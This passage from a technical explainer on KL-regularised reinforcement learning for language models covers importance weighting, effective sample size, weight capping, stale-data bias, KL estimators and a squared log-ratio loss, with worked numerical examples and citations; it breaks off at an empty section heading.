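Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the second moment can overstate the number of samples required. Let L = KL(π* ‖ ν), the average of log w over responses from π*, and let s be the typical distance of log w from that average. They prove that about exp(L + O(s)) samples are enough for an accurate estimate and that exp(L − O(s)) are too few, where O(s) is a modest multiple of s. The number needed therefore grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence, though this rule is informative only if s is small compared with L. The result also requires that ν cover π* and that the averaged quantity have a finite mean square under π*.

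The lower limit comes from the worst case, the constant function 1. Its weighted average is the average weight, which should be 1. With too few samples, it probably falls well short because the sample lacks the rare, high-weight responses that contribute most of the average. A different function gives the same limit for weights divided by their sum.

Their coin-toss example uses sets of 100 tosses of a fair coin to study a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The KL criterion requires about 10^16 sets, and the variance criterion about 3 × 10^21. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds the second moment and that the gap between them has no upper limit. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), which criterion applies depends on the quantities one wants to estimate and on whether the second moment is finite.

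For the 200-step response, if log w is normally distributed, L is half the logarithm of the second moment, or 4.9. The KL rule then gives about 130 samples instead of 17,300. But s is 3.1, so the true requirement could easily be in the thousands. At 2,000 steps, even the KL rule gives about 10^21 samples.

The three-response example violates the condition on s. With data from π_ref, L is 0.993, so the rule suggests about three samples, yet even 50 usually miss c. The rule fails because log w takes only two very different values, −0.43 and 3.57. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that handles such cases. As a problem becomes harder, the estimate stays accurate if and only if the weight of a sample drawn from the target, divided by the number of samples, tends to zero. Here 36% of responses from π* have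 a weight of 35.5, so an accurate estimate needs many times 35.5 samples. This agrees with the 300 draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing c.

### Normalising and capping the weights

Calculating w exactly also requires the normalising constant Z(x), which is usually unknown. Self-normalising avoids this requirement by computing (π_ref/ν) exp(r/β) for each response to a prompt and dividing by the sum over the responses sampled for that prompt. Zhu and colleagues do this with a softmax, which amounts to estimating Z(x) from the batch.

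Self-normalised estimates are biased, but the bias vanishes as the number of samples grows. Fitting a model completely to a weighted batch produces the same bias, because the model's probabilities must sum to one. Over many batches of 50 responses from π_ref, the fitted probability of c averages 0.22 instead of 0.355. With the replay buffer, the bias is only about 0.01. If each prompt has only one stored response, the normalised weight is always 1, so the correction disappears and training becomes plain imitation. Zhu and colleagues identify small batches as a failure case of the forward KL and subtract a baseline from the weights to counter it.

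Capping the weights at a maximum C reduces their variance, but the model then fits a distribution proportional to min(w, C) × ν = min(π*, Cν), where ν is the data distribution. This shifts the target toward the data, an error that more data does not remove. With a cap of 2 on the replay buffer, the effective share rises from 51% to 64%, but the fitted probability of a falls from 0.586 to 0.491 and that of c rises to 0.437.

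Some methods discard samples with extreme weights instead of capping them. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe IcePop, which drops any token whose ratio lies outside a fixed interval. In the example, dropping samples with weights above 2 would remove every a, and the model would give c with probability 0.86. Discarding can introduce a much larger bias than capping at the same threshold, because a capped response keeps some weight.

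Practical methods often combine clipping with normalisation. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips the importance weight of each whole response, then normalises the weights over the correct responses to a prompt. It acknowledges that both steps introduce errors. If a prompt's group of responses contains no correct one, this correction is unavailable, and the method relies on a separate term based on correct responses from the reference model.

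### Ratios for single tokens

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses importance weights to target the current policy π_θ instead of π*. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward or advantage. This requires samples from π_θ, so responses drawn from ν are weighted by π_θ/ν. The formulas for variance and effective sample size are the same, with π_θ in place of π*.

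For a whole response, this weight is again a product over tokens. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that these whole-trajectory weights are one of only two ways to keep the optimal policy a stationary point of this kind of update, but consider them impractical for language models because of their high variance. Popular algorithms such as PPO and GRPO instead multiply each token's update by that token's ratio, π_θ(y_t|s_t)/ν(y_t|s_t), where s_t is the prompt and the text so far.

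The per-token ratio has much lower variance, but it corrects only the choice of the next token. The prefixes still come from ν. If the old policy often began proofs in a way the current policy rarely would, training keeps updating the policy on that beginning. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the two kinds of weight are unbiased for different quantities. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the per-token objective as a first-order approximation of the exact one, so it is accurate only while the two policies are close.

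Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that multiplies the ratios up to the current token and leaves out the later ones. The later ratios average 1 and do not affect the current token, so dropping them reduces variance without adding bias. The reduction is large at the start of a response and disappears at the end, where the product covers nearly every token. Their full method also clips these products, which reintroduces some bias.

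This shortcut is hard to apply to the forward KL because it would require the probability that π* gives to an unfinished response, which depends on the soft value of the prefix. For a complete response, the reward is enough to calculate the weight up to the constant Z.

The GSPO algorithm weights each whole response by the geometric mean of its token ratios. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this makes the bias depend on the response's length. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the correct weight, which is the product of the ratios, is about 7.3 for 200 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens, but GSPO gives both responses a weight of 1.01.

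PPO also clips its ratios. Once a token's ratio leaves an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2, the token contributes no gradient if the update would push the ratio further out. Yao and colleagues argue that the ratio poorly measures how much a policy has changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, although the policy has barely changed. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is still inside the interval, although about a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. Clipping therefore tends to suppress learning about rare tokens.

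Another option is to drop the ratio. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that this removes the variance the ratio causes but introduces a bias that grows with the mismatch between the two policies.

### Measurements in language-model training

Yu and colleagues measured the mismatch between generation and training software on mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parts. A tiny numerical difference can change a token's route, and the two programs then sometimes assign the token very different probabilities. The differences were small in an ordinary dense model. The moments they report for a trained mixture-of-experts model imply that the per-token ratio of the two probabilities has a second moment of about 23, so exact correction would reduce the effective sample size to about 4% of the number of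 tokens. They conclude that exact correction is unbiased but unstable, and they cap the ratio more tightly for tokens the model is confident about. This method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

If the source policy covers the target policy and the recorded probabilities are correct, the expected importance weight is 1 however different the policies are. Do and colleagues plotted whole-trajectory weights between the learning policy and the program that generated their data, and they took the mean's deviation from 1 as a sign of mismatch and sampling bias. A deviation in the observed mean suggests either that trajectories with large weights are missing or over-represented in the sample, or that the recorded probabilities are wrong.

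Li and colleagues separated the effects of numerical differences from those of stale data. They trained two small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The program that generated responses used low-precision numbers in one condition and the initial model throughout in the other. The table gives the final accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training. The ratios are per token and capped at 2. Centring subtracts the average gradient of the log-probability under the generating policy, which removes part of the bias without using a ratio.

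| Correction | Low-precision generation | Stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratio and centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The best correction recovered all the accuracy lost to low precision but only about 69% of the accuracy lost to staleness. The error from low precision stayed near 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, while the error from staleness grew as the model moved away from its starting point. A very uneven whole-response weight does not always mean the data is harmful. On long responses, the low-precision errors added up to 8.9 nats, enough to change the weight by a factor of about 7,000, but the bias left in the centred update was no larger than ordinary gradient noise.

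With stale data, the effective sample size was a useful warning sign. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below half the batch at step 11. At the same step, the divergence between the model trained with capped ratios and the on-policy model first exceeded the divergence between two on-policy runs. By step 30, it was 152 times that level. These are short runs on one puzzle, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues found the same sequence with a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They used data up to 10 updates old and capped whole-response weights at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest among the capping and masking methods they tried. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the model moved rapidly away from the policy that generated its data, and its accuracy dropped. *Beyond Precision* (2026) likewise reports that capping or discarding weights sometimes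 only postpones a collapse.

Both groups therefore use the effective sample size to decide when to stop relying on the weights. Huang, Zhang and colleagues reduce the learning rate as the effective sample size falls, and choose a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. Using data up to two updates old, their method matched the best accuracy of synchronous training on a long tool-use task in about 42 hours instead of 105. Li and colleagues copy the current model to the generating program when the effective sample size drops below half the batch, so the next responses are on-policy again.

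## Does reversing the direction of the KL divergence avoid the problem?

Minimising the reverse KL is equivalent to ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning. It requires only responses from the model being trained, π_θ, which a developer can always generate. But π_θ changes with every update, so those responses are strictly valid for only one step. Responses from π_ref stay valid for the forward KL throughout training because π_ref and π* are fixed.

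### Where the gradient requires the current policy

For one prompt, the reverse KL is

KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log( π_θ(y|x) / π*(y|x) ).

The parameters θ appear both in front of the logarithm and inside it, so the product rule gives two sums:

Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) log( π_θ(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) + Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x).

The second sum equals Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x), which is the gradient of a total that is always 1, so it is zero. In the first sum, ∇π_θ equals π_θ ∇log π_θ. This turns it into an average over the model's own responses:

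∇KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = E_π_θ[ log( π_θ(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

Putting in the formula for π* and multiplying by −β gives the direction in which to move the model:

E_π_θ[ ( r(x,y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − V*(x) ) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

The soft value V* is the same for every response to the prompt, so it only multiplies E_π_θ[∇log π_θ], which is zero. Nobody therefore has to compute the normalising constant, and any other number that does not depend on the response can replace V*. Developers usually subtract such a number, called a baseline, to reduce noise. A common choice is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

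Both steps require responses sampled from π_θ. If the responses come from another distribution ν, the average gives each one the wrong weight. The baseline is also no longer harmless, because E_ν[∇log π_θ] is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the stored data, which is generally not zero. Subtracting a baseline of 0.6 therefore adds a term that lowers the likelihood of every stored response, with weight 0.6. Tang and colleagues warn about this when they derive their loss, in which the baseline is part of the objective.

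With fresh data, the reverse KL handles unlucky batches better than the forward KL. If 50 responses from the initial model in the three-response example contain no c, every reward and every log-ratio is zero, so the model does not change, whereas the forward KL would have lowered the probability of c. With the reverse KL, the model still learns nothing until a c is sampled.

### What stale data do to the update

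Tang and colleagues tested the most direct way of using stored data on a problem small enough to tabulate every probability. They averaged the reward term over responses from π_ref, subtracted the average reward of the other responses, and computed the KL penalty exactly. The resulting policy did not converge to π*.

In the three-response example, the model starts at π_ref, so the stored data are on-policy for the first update, and that update is correct. After that, fresh and stored data give different updates. With fresh data, the reward pushes up the logit of c with an expected strength of π_θ(c)(1 − π_θ(c)), which starts at 0.0099 and reaches 0.23 at the optimum. With stored data, c remains 1% of the responses even as the model improves, so the push stays at 0.0099. The penalty grows as c becomes more likely, and it cancels this push when the probability of c is about 0.033, well below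 the optimum of 0.355.

The regularised reward at that point is 0.029, about a fifth of the way from the reference policy's 0.010 to the optimum of 0.107. Collecting more responses from π_ref would not help, because this result already uses the exact average. A model that started out giving c more than 99.6% of the time would instead move towards always giving c, because the gradient of the penalty vanishes there while the gradient from the stored data does not.

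The next table gives the final probability of c for three sources of data, with and without the baseline. The penalty is exact in every case.

| Source of responses | Without baseline | With baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| π_ref | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Replay buffer (20% a, 20% b, 60% c) | 0.52 | 0.28 |

For the replay buffer, the baseline, which is meant only to reduce noise, moves the answer from well above the target to below it. It also drives the probability of b toward zero, although π* gives b a probability of 0.059. The buffer contains as many b's as a's, so the baseline pushes both down equally hard, and the penalty is too weak to offset this for a response as rare as b.

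The developer can correct the error gradually by refreshing the data. If the developer trains on responses from π_ref until the probability of c settles at 0.033, then repeatedly draws new responses from the latest model and retrains, the probability rises to 0.069, then 0.114, and eventually 0.355. It does not overshoot as it did with advantage-weighted regression, because the penalty still uses the original π_ref. Without new data, the model stays short of π*.

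Without a penalty, nothing counteracts the policy gradient. When Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an unregularised policy gradient on a fixed set of responses from π_ref, its accuracy fell sharply after repeated passes over the data. They did not see this with fresh responses. A likely cause is the negative weight on stored failures, which keeps lowering their probability long after the model has stopped producing them.

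### Correcting the gradient with a ratio

The importance weight π_θ(y|x)/ν(y|x) makes both steps of the derivation valid again, so subtracting a baseline no longer changes the expected gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the corrected gradient when the reference is the old policy that generated the data.

In that special case the two directions of the penalty differ in a useful way. Let w be π_θ/π_old and A the advantage. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) derives these gradients, both averaged over responses from π_old:

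- with the penalty KL(π_old ‖ π_θ): (wA + β) ∇log π_θ
- with the penalty KL(π_θ ‖ π_old): w(A − β log w) ∇log π_θ

The first penalty needs no ratio. It adds β to the coefficient of every stored response, which amounts to imitating the data. The second penalty needs the ratio because it averages over π_θ. The reward term needs the ratio with either penalty, so choosing the first removes only part of the problem.

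The ratio brings back the variance of importance weighting, which grows as the model improves. With data from π_ref, every weight is 1 at the start of training, but by the time the model reaches π*, the weights are as uneven as those for the forward KL.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

The example used an exact penalty, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), but for whole responses it is a sum over every possible text. Developers estimate it from sampled responses, usually with one of three formulas that a blog post by the researcher John Schulman made popular. Write ℓ for the log-ratio log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and δ for π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x). The estimators are

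k1 = ℓ, k2 = ½ℓ², k3 = δ − 1 + ℓ.

When responses are sampled from π_θ, k1 is correct on average, but single estimates are noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. k3 is never negative, and it is also correct on average as long as π_θ can produce every response that π_ref can. k2 is biased. At the optimum of the three-response example, it averages 2.33, while the true divergence is 0.99.

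*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that k3 can have unbounded variance. It proposes an estimator that computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response, and this estimator never has more variance than k1. The text before each position still comes from a sampled response, so this method also needs responses from π_θ.

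A good estimate of the divergence can have a useless gradient. θ affects the true divergence through both the probabilities in the formula and which responses get sampled. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in training, accounts only for the effect through the probabilities in the formula. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the average of each estimator's gradient when computed this way. The last column below applies their result to the three-response example, with fresh data and β = 0.25.

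| Estimator | Factor multiplying ∇log π_θ | Average gradient | Final probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | zero | approaches 1 |
| k2 | ℓ | gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | 0.355 |
| k3 | 1 − δ | gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | 0.753 |

Differentiating k1 adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives exactly the right gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimator of the divergence. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped, so the model converges to βπ_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same kind of solution and adds that λ must exceed the highest reward. In the example, λ is only slightly above 1, so the rewarded response gets far more probability than it has under π*.

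*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 1 − δ as a first-order approximation of ℓ. The approximation is close while the model stays near the reference. If the model makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference does, ℓ is 4.6 but 1 − δ is only 0.99, so k3 restrains the model too weakly. If the model makes a response one hundredth as likely, ℓ is −4.6 but 1 − δ is −99, which can cause a very large update.

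A developer can also subtract the estimate from the reward without differentiating it. This is correct for k1, because it gives r − βℓ, the expression in the reverse KL gradient. PPO implementations for language models typically do this, whereas GRPO differentiates k3 as a separate loss. Subtracting k3 from the reward causes a different error. The penalty's average gradient is then that of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) minus that of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), so it also rewards the model for making the reference's responses less likely. In the example, the probability of c then goes to 1.

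All these results assume that responses are sampled from π_θ. On stored data, the correct methods need to weight each response by the ratio π_θ/ν. When k2 is differentiated, this ratio must be treated as a constant. With k1 or k3, the ratio must be differentiated as well, because the weighted average then equals the true divergence for every θ and so has the right gradient. Liu and colleagues note that PPO applies its ratio to the reward and the penalty together, but that implementations which add the penalty as a separate loss commonly omit the ratio. Without the ratio, differentiating k2 on stored data no longer estimates the reverse KL gradient. Tang and Munos nevertheless identify the squared log-ratio as the only penalty that preserves the optimal policy on such data.

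Text adds another source of error. Many programs compute a penalty at each token and add up the gradients. Tang and Munos point out that this ignores how an early token changes the later ones. A first token that leads to an unfamiliar context can make every later token diverge from the reference, but the summed gradient leaves out that token's effect on the later penalties.

### Do the wrong gradients matter in training?

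The choice between the correct gradient and the differentiated k3 matters little when the model stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and the two methods reached similar rewards at a given divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one. This task has no reward, so the larger model is the target, and the smaller one starts far from it. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the differentiated k3 made little progress. Including the effect of early tokens on later ones in the gradient reduced the divergence even faster.

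Liu and colleagues compared the estimators on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using only fresh responses and a much larger β of 0.5. Differentiating k1 gave training curves nearly indistinguishable from those without a penalty. k2 kept the model closer to the reference than k3 did, and rewards varied less. In a 7-billion-parameter model, k3 sometimes had higher accuracy in the early and middle phases of training, which is consistent with it restraining the model less. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also found k2 stable when training diffusion language models, whereas with k1 the estimated divergence became negative and the gradients grew uncontrollably.

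The broadest comparison is in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which tested k1 and k3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each both as a number in the reward and as a differentiated loss. With fresh data and four values of β between 0.05 and 1, the results largely followed the theory. Training with k1 was stable when it was in the reward but unstable for several values of β when it was a loss, probably because of the noise it adds. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Using k3 as a loss was stable but produced less accurate models than k1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward had an average relative advantage of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model.

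The two penalties may differ in strength even with the same β, but it is doubtful that this explains even part of the gap. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy with both methods, so if k3 differed only in being weaker, it should have done better.

Shah and colleagues repeated the comparison with stale data, where all four configurations have biased gradients. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the Countdown puzzle at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (higher levels mean older data), with β = 0.005. Training remained stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, but was unstable with each of the other two configurations and with no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at level 10, and k1 in the reward again had the better final scores.

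An inexact penalty can therefore be much better than none when data are stale. It keeps the model near its starting point, which also limits how far it can drift from the policies that generated its data. These results do not conflict with the fixed-point calculation, because a run can be stable and gain accuracy while it moves toward a policy other than π*. The data in these runs were replaced continually, so the mismatch was far smaller than with a fixed dataset from π_ref.

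### When the model cannot match the target

If the model cannot represent π*, minimising the two directions of the divergence gives different approximations. Suppose a model generates two words independently, and the target gives "yes yes" and "no no" 49% probability each and the two mixed answers 1% each. The forward KL is lowest when the model generates each word half the time, so half its answers are mixed. The reverse KL is lowest when it almost always generates the same word, say "yes". About 95% of its answers are then "yes yes", about 5% are mixed, and almost none are "no no".

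*TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) uses the reverse direction because, when the stored data contain two good ways to act, a policy fitted with the forward KL often chooses actions between them that nobody has tried. The reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on some answers and drop others is a disadvantage when the data are on-policy, because the model seldom samples the answers it has dropped. In the two-word example, it would produce "no no" less than once in a thousand attempts, so it would be slow to learn that answer if it became the better one.

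Ordinary language models choose each word based on the earlier ones, so they could match this target exactly, and the difference between the two directions probably matters less for them. It can still appear when training is limited. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning may forget less than supervised fine-tuning. According to the book, the reverse KL can shift the behaviour the model is learning and leave older behaviour alone, whereas fitting new examples with the forward KL takes probability away from older behaviour.

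The KL penalty toward π_ref can also use either direction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got better results on mathematics with reverse KL. It suggests that the forward penalty kept the model's outputs more varied than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

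## How does a squared error on log-probabilities remove the need for on-policy samples?

Each direction of the KL divergence is an average over a particular distribution, and training on data from another distribution moves the result away from π*. In WebRL, Qi and colleagues instead measure the distance from π* by averaging the squared difference between log π_θ and log π* over stored actions.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

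A model that equals the optimal policy satisfies log π_θ(y|x) = log π*(y|x) for every response. One can push a model toward an equality by minimising the squared difference between its two sides:

E_ν[ ( log π_θ(y|x) − log π*(y|x) )² ].

The formula for the optimal policy gives log π* = log π_ref + A*/β. Substituting this and multiplying by β², which does not move the minimum, gives the squared log-ratio loss:

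L(θ) = E_ν[ ( β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − A*(x,y) )² ].

WebRL uses the same loss, with a page s and an action a in place of x and y. The expression inside the square contains only a single response's advantage and its two log-probabilities, which come from running the two models on it. We assume for now that the advantage is exact, although it contains the soft value, which developers have to estimate. The loss does not use the probability that the data source gave to the response, so it applies equally to text from people, other models or old checkpoints.

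### Why the minimum does not depend on the data

A square is never negative, so an average of squares is zero only if every response that ν can produce contributes zero. If ν gives every response some probability and the model can represent π*, the loss is zero at π_θ = π* and positive everywhere else. Changing ν changes how much each error counts, but π* remains the only minimiser as long as every response still has some probability.

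The log difference inside a KL divergence is also zero for every response when the two policies are equal. When they differ, it can be negative, so an average with the wrong weights can fall below zero. In the three-response example, the average of log π* − log π_θ over the replay buffer (20% a, 20% b and 60% c) is zero when the model equals π*, but reaches its lowest value, −0.345, when the model copies the buffer's proportions. The average of the opposite difference, log π_θ − log π*, has no lowest value on stored data, because it falls without limit as the model's probability for any stored response approaches zero. A KL divergence has its minimum at equality only because its weights come from the distribution that appears first in the log difference. Squaring the difference makes each term smallest when the policies are equal, so the average is also smallest there, whatever the weights.

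Gradient descent could still get stuck before reaching this minimum. It cannot if the model has a separate logit for each response. Let e(y) be the remaining error, A* − β log(π_θ/π_ref), which equals β log(π*/π_θ). The expected push on the logit of y is then proportional to

ν(y) e(y) − π_θ(y) E_ν[e].

If this is zero for every response, all the errors have the same sign as their average. They cannot all be positive, because π* would then exceed π_θ on every response even though both sum to one, and they cannot all be negative for the same reason. Every error must therefore be zero, so the model stops changing only when it equals π*.

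Training on responses from π_ref and training on the replay buffer both end with probabilities of 0.586, 0.059 and 0.355 for a, b and c, but the data affect the speed. Without the common factor 2β, the initial gradient on the logit of c has magnitude 0.0099 with data from π_ref and 0.53 with the buffer, where c is sixty times as common.

On the same data, the stale policy gradient averaged the reward over stored responses but the penalty over the model's own. A response could therefore have a large weight in one average and a small weight in the other, so the reward and penalty balanced at a policy other than π*. The squared error combines a response's reward, soft value and log-ratio into a single number with a single weight. That number is zero at π*, so π* minimises the error whatever the weights are.

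The losses also respond differently to an unlucky batch. Suppose 50 responses from π_ref contain a and b in a ratio of ten to one, and no c. Fitting the forward KL to this batch reduces the probability of c to zero, the reverse KL update leaves it unchanged, and the squared error raises it. Under the squared error, an exact fit to the two observed responses assigns probability 0.586 to a and 0.059 to b, which leaves 0.355 for c. This is possible because the soft value of 0.107 already reflects the existence of a rewarded response. If several responses were missing from the batch, the fit would determine only their total probability.

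### What the update does to a sampled response

Differentiating the loss gives

∇L(θ) = −2β E_ν[ ( A*(x,y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so each sampled response contributes the ordinary fine-tuning direction, ∇log π_θ, multiplied by a coefficient that can be positive or negative. According to Qi and colleagues, the update raises the probability of an action with positive advantage, strongly if the model's probability is below the reference policy's and more gently if it is already above. The update lowers the probability of an action with negative advantage, but less so if the model's probability is already below the reference's.

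The coefficient equals β log(π*/π_θ), so the update from a sampled response raises its probability if π_θ is below π* and lowers it if π_θ is above π*. This direction does not always match the sign of the advantage. The next table shows a model that gives responses a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

| Response | π_θ | π* | A* | β × log-ratio | Coefficient | Effect on a sampled response |
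|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.586 | −0.107 | −0.147 | +0.040 | raises it |
| b | 0.10 | 0.059 | −0.107 | +0.026 | −0.134 | lowers it |
| c | 0.40 | 0.355 | +0.893 | +0.922 | −0.030 | lowers it |

Response a gets no reward, but the model has lowered its probability too far, so the update raises it. Response c is the only rewarded one, but the update lowers its probability because the model already gives it more often than the penalty justifies.

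Qi and colleagues criticised the forward KL because its weights are always positive. The squared error allows negative coefficients, so it can lower the probability of a bad action directly, rather than only by raising the probability of better actions in the batch. This matters for web agents because many of their attempts fail. Discarding the failures wastes expensive interactions, and imitating them, even with small weights, risks teaching the agent to repeat their mistakes.

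Unlike the forward KL, the loss also doesn't require a new click at each stored page. A developer can keep the old click and estimate its advantage from the recorded next page and the outcome of the attempt.

### On the model's own samples, the gradient is that of the reverse KL

Write Δ(y) for log π_θ(y|x) − log π*(y|x). The target π* is fixed, so differentiating half the squared difference for one response gives

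∇ ½Δ(y)² = Δ(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x).

If the responses come from the current model, the average of this expression is

E_π_θ[ log( π_θ(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ],

which is exactly the reverse KL gradient, ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π*). Tang and Munos prove the same identity with π_ref in place of π*, where half the squared log-ratio is the k2 estimator of the penalty. Replacing π_ref by π* brings the reward into the square as well, so a single term covers the whole objective.

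The identity requires treating the sampled responses as fixed data, as automatic differentiation does. Otherwise the gradient would contain a second term, E_π_θ[½Δ² ∇log π_θ]. Training would then minimise the average squared error over the model's own responses, which has the same minimum but a different gradient elsewhere.

With fresh samples, then, the squared error and KL-regularised policy gradient make the same update on average, apart from a constant factor, but their noise can differ. At π*, every coefficient of the squared error is zero, so even a batch of two responses leaves the model unchanged, unlike with the forward KL. A policy gradient with an inexact baseline has nonzero coefficients at π*, which cancel only on average. This may explain why, in small tabular experiments by Tang and Munos, a policy gradient combined with correctly estimated KL gradients approached π* but levelled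 off at a distance that shrank with more samples per update. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, likewise say that the squared error has lower variance than the standard policy gradient near the optimum.

With stored data, the two methods share only their optimum. The average of Δ ∇log π_θ over ν is not the gradient of the reverse KL, and a step along it can lower the regularised reward. Suppose the model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the data are almost entirely c. The model produces c slightly too often, so minimising the squared error lowers c's probability. The freed probability goes to a and b in nearly equal parts, although b is already five times as likely as it should be. The regularised reward falls for a while and recovers only once the few stored copies of a and b have influenced the model enough.

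### Which updates leave the optimal policy in place

Other choices of weights and baselines might seem to work equally well on stored data. Cao and colleagues examine this for a broad class of updates, which move the model in the direction

E_ν[ ω(y) ( r(x,y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − b(x) ) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

Here ω weights the whole response, b is a baseline for the prompt, and both may depend on the current policy. The squared error corresponds to ω = 1 and b = V*, apart from a constant factor. The importance-weighted policy gradient has ω = π_θ/ν. Leaving out the log-ratio gives updates without a KL penalty.

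They call an update consistent if it averages zero at the optimal policy, so that a model that has reached π* stays there. This is a weaker requirement than unbiasedness, because away from π* the update may point in a different direction from the true gradient. Their Proposition 1 shows that, for a model that generates its response token by token, a consistent update must satisfy at least one of two conditions at π*:

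- ω is proportional to π*(y|x)/ν(y|x), the importance weight of the whole response, or
- the update includes the KL penalty, and b equals the soft value V*(x).

Without the penalty, only whole-response weights remain, and the proposition then constrains them only for responses whose reward differs from the baseline.

The proof starts from the equality behind the squared error, which is that β times the log-ratio equals r − V* at π*. The bracket in the update therefore equals V*(x) − b(x) for every response. If b is V*, the update is zero. Otherwise the bracket is a nonzero constant, and the update is zero only if the weighted average of ∇log π* is zero. With one logit per response, this requires ν(y)ω(y) to be proportional to π*(y), which makes ω an importance weight. For text, the same argument applies at each prefix. The weighted data must divide among the possible next tokens in proportion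 to their probabilities under π*, and multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response.

With the KL penalty, the optimal policy adjusts each response's probability until the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response, so subtracting one baseline per prompt gives zero for all of them. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives a highest-reward response, and no single baseline can cancel both that reward and the lower rewards of other responses.

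A wrong baseline can badly distort training on stored data. If we leave the responses in the replay buffer unweighted and set b to the buffer's average reward of 0.6 instead of the soft value of 0.107, the bracket at π* is −0.493 for every response. This lowers the probability of responses that are common in the buffer, and c is the most common, at 60% of the data. Training ends with c at a probability of about 0.05, even though it is the only rewarded response.

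With the correct baseline, π* remains the minimiser for any positive weights ω, because weighting the data has the same effect as changing ν. A developer can therefore cap importance weights without shifting the target, unlike with the forward KL.

The conditions in Proposition 1 are necessary but do not guarantee that training reaches π*. For example, a weight of ω = −1 with the baseline V* meets the second condition. A model already at π* would stay there, but from any other starting point the update would increase the squared error. For ω = 1, the argument about the signs of the errors shows that this cannot happen in the simple case where each response has its own logit. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so neither result is enough to predict how its training will go.

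Cao and colleagues also assume that each action has a fixed result. This holds for text, where the next state is the old text plus one token, but a click on a website may lead to different pages by chance. A page that happens to be favourable can make the total return exceed V* even under the optimal policy, and an update for the whole trajectory then weights every later action by the same positive surplus. These updates cancel on average if the later actions come from π*, but if they come from an old agent, they reinforce whatever that agent tended to do on that page. WebRL's loss compares one step at a time, so with exact soft values, chance in the next page adds noise to the click's advantage but doesn't affect the updates for later clicks.

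### Earlier forms of the idea

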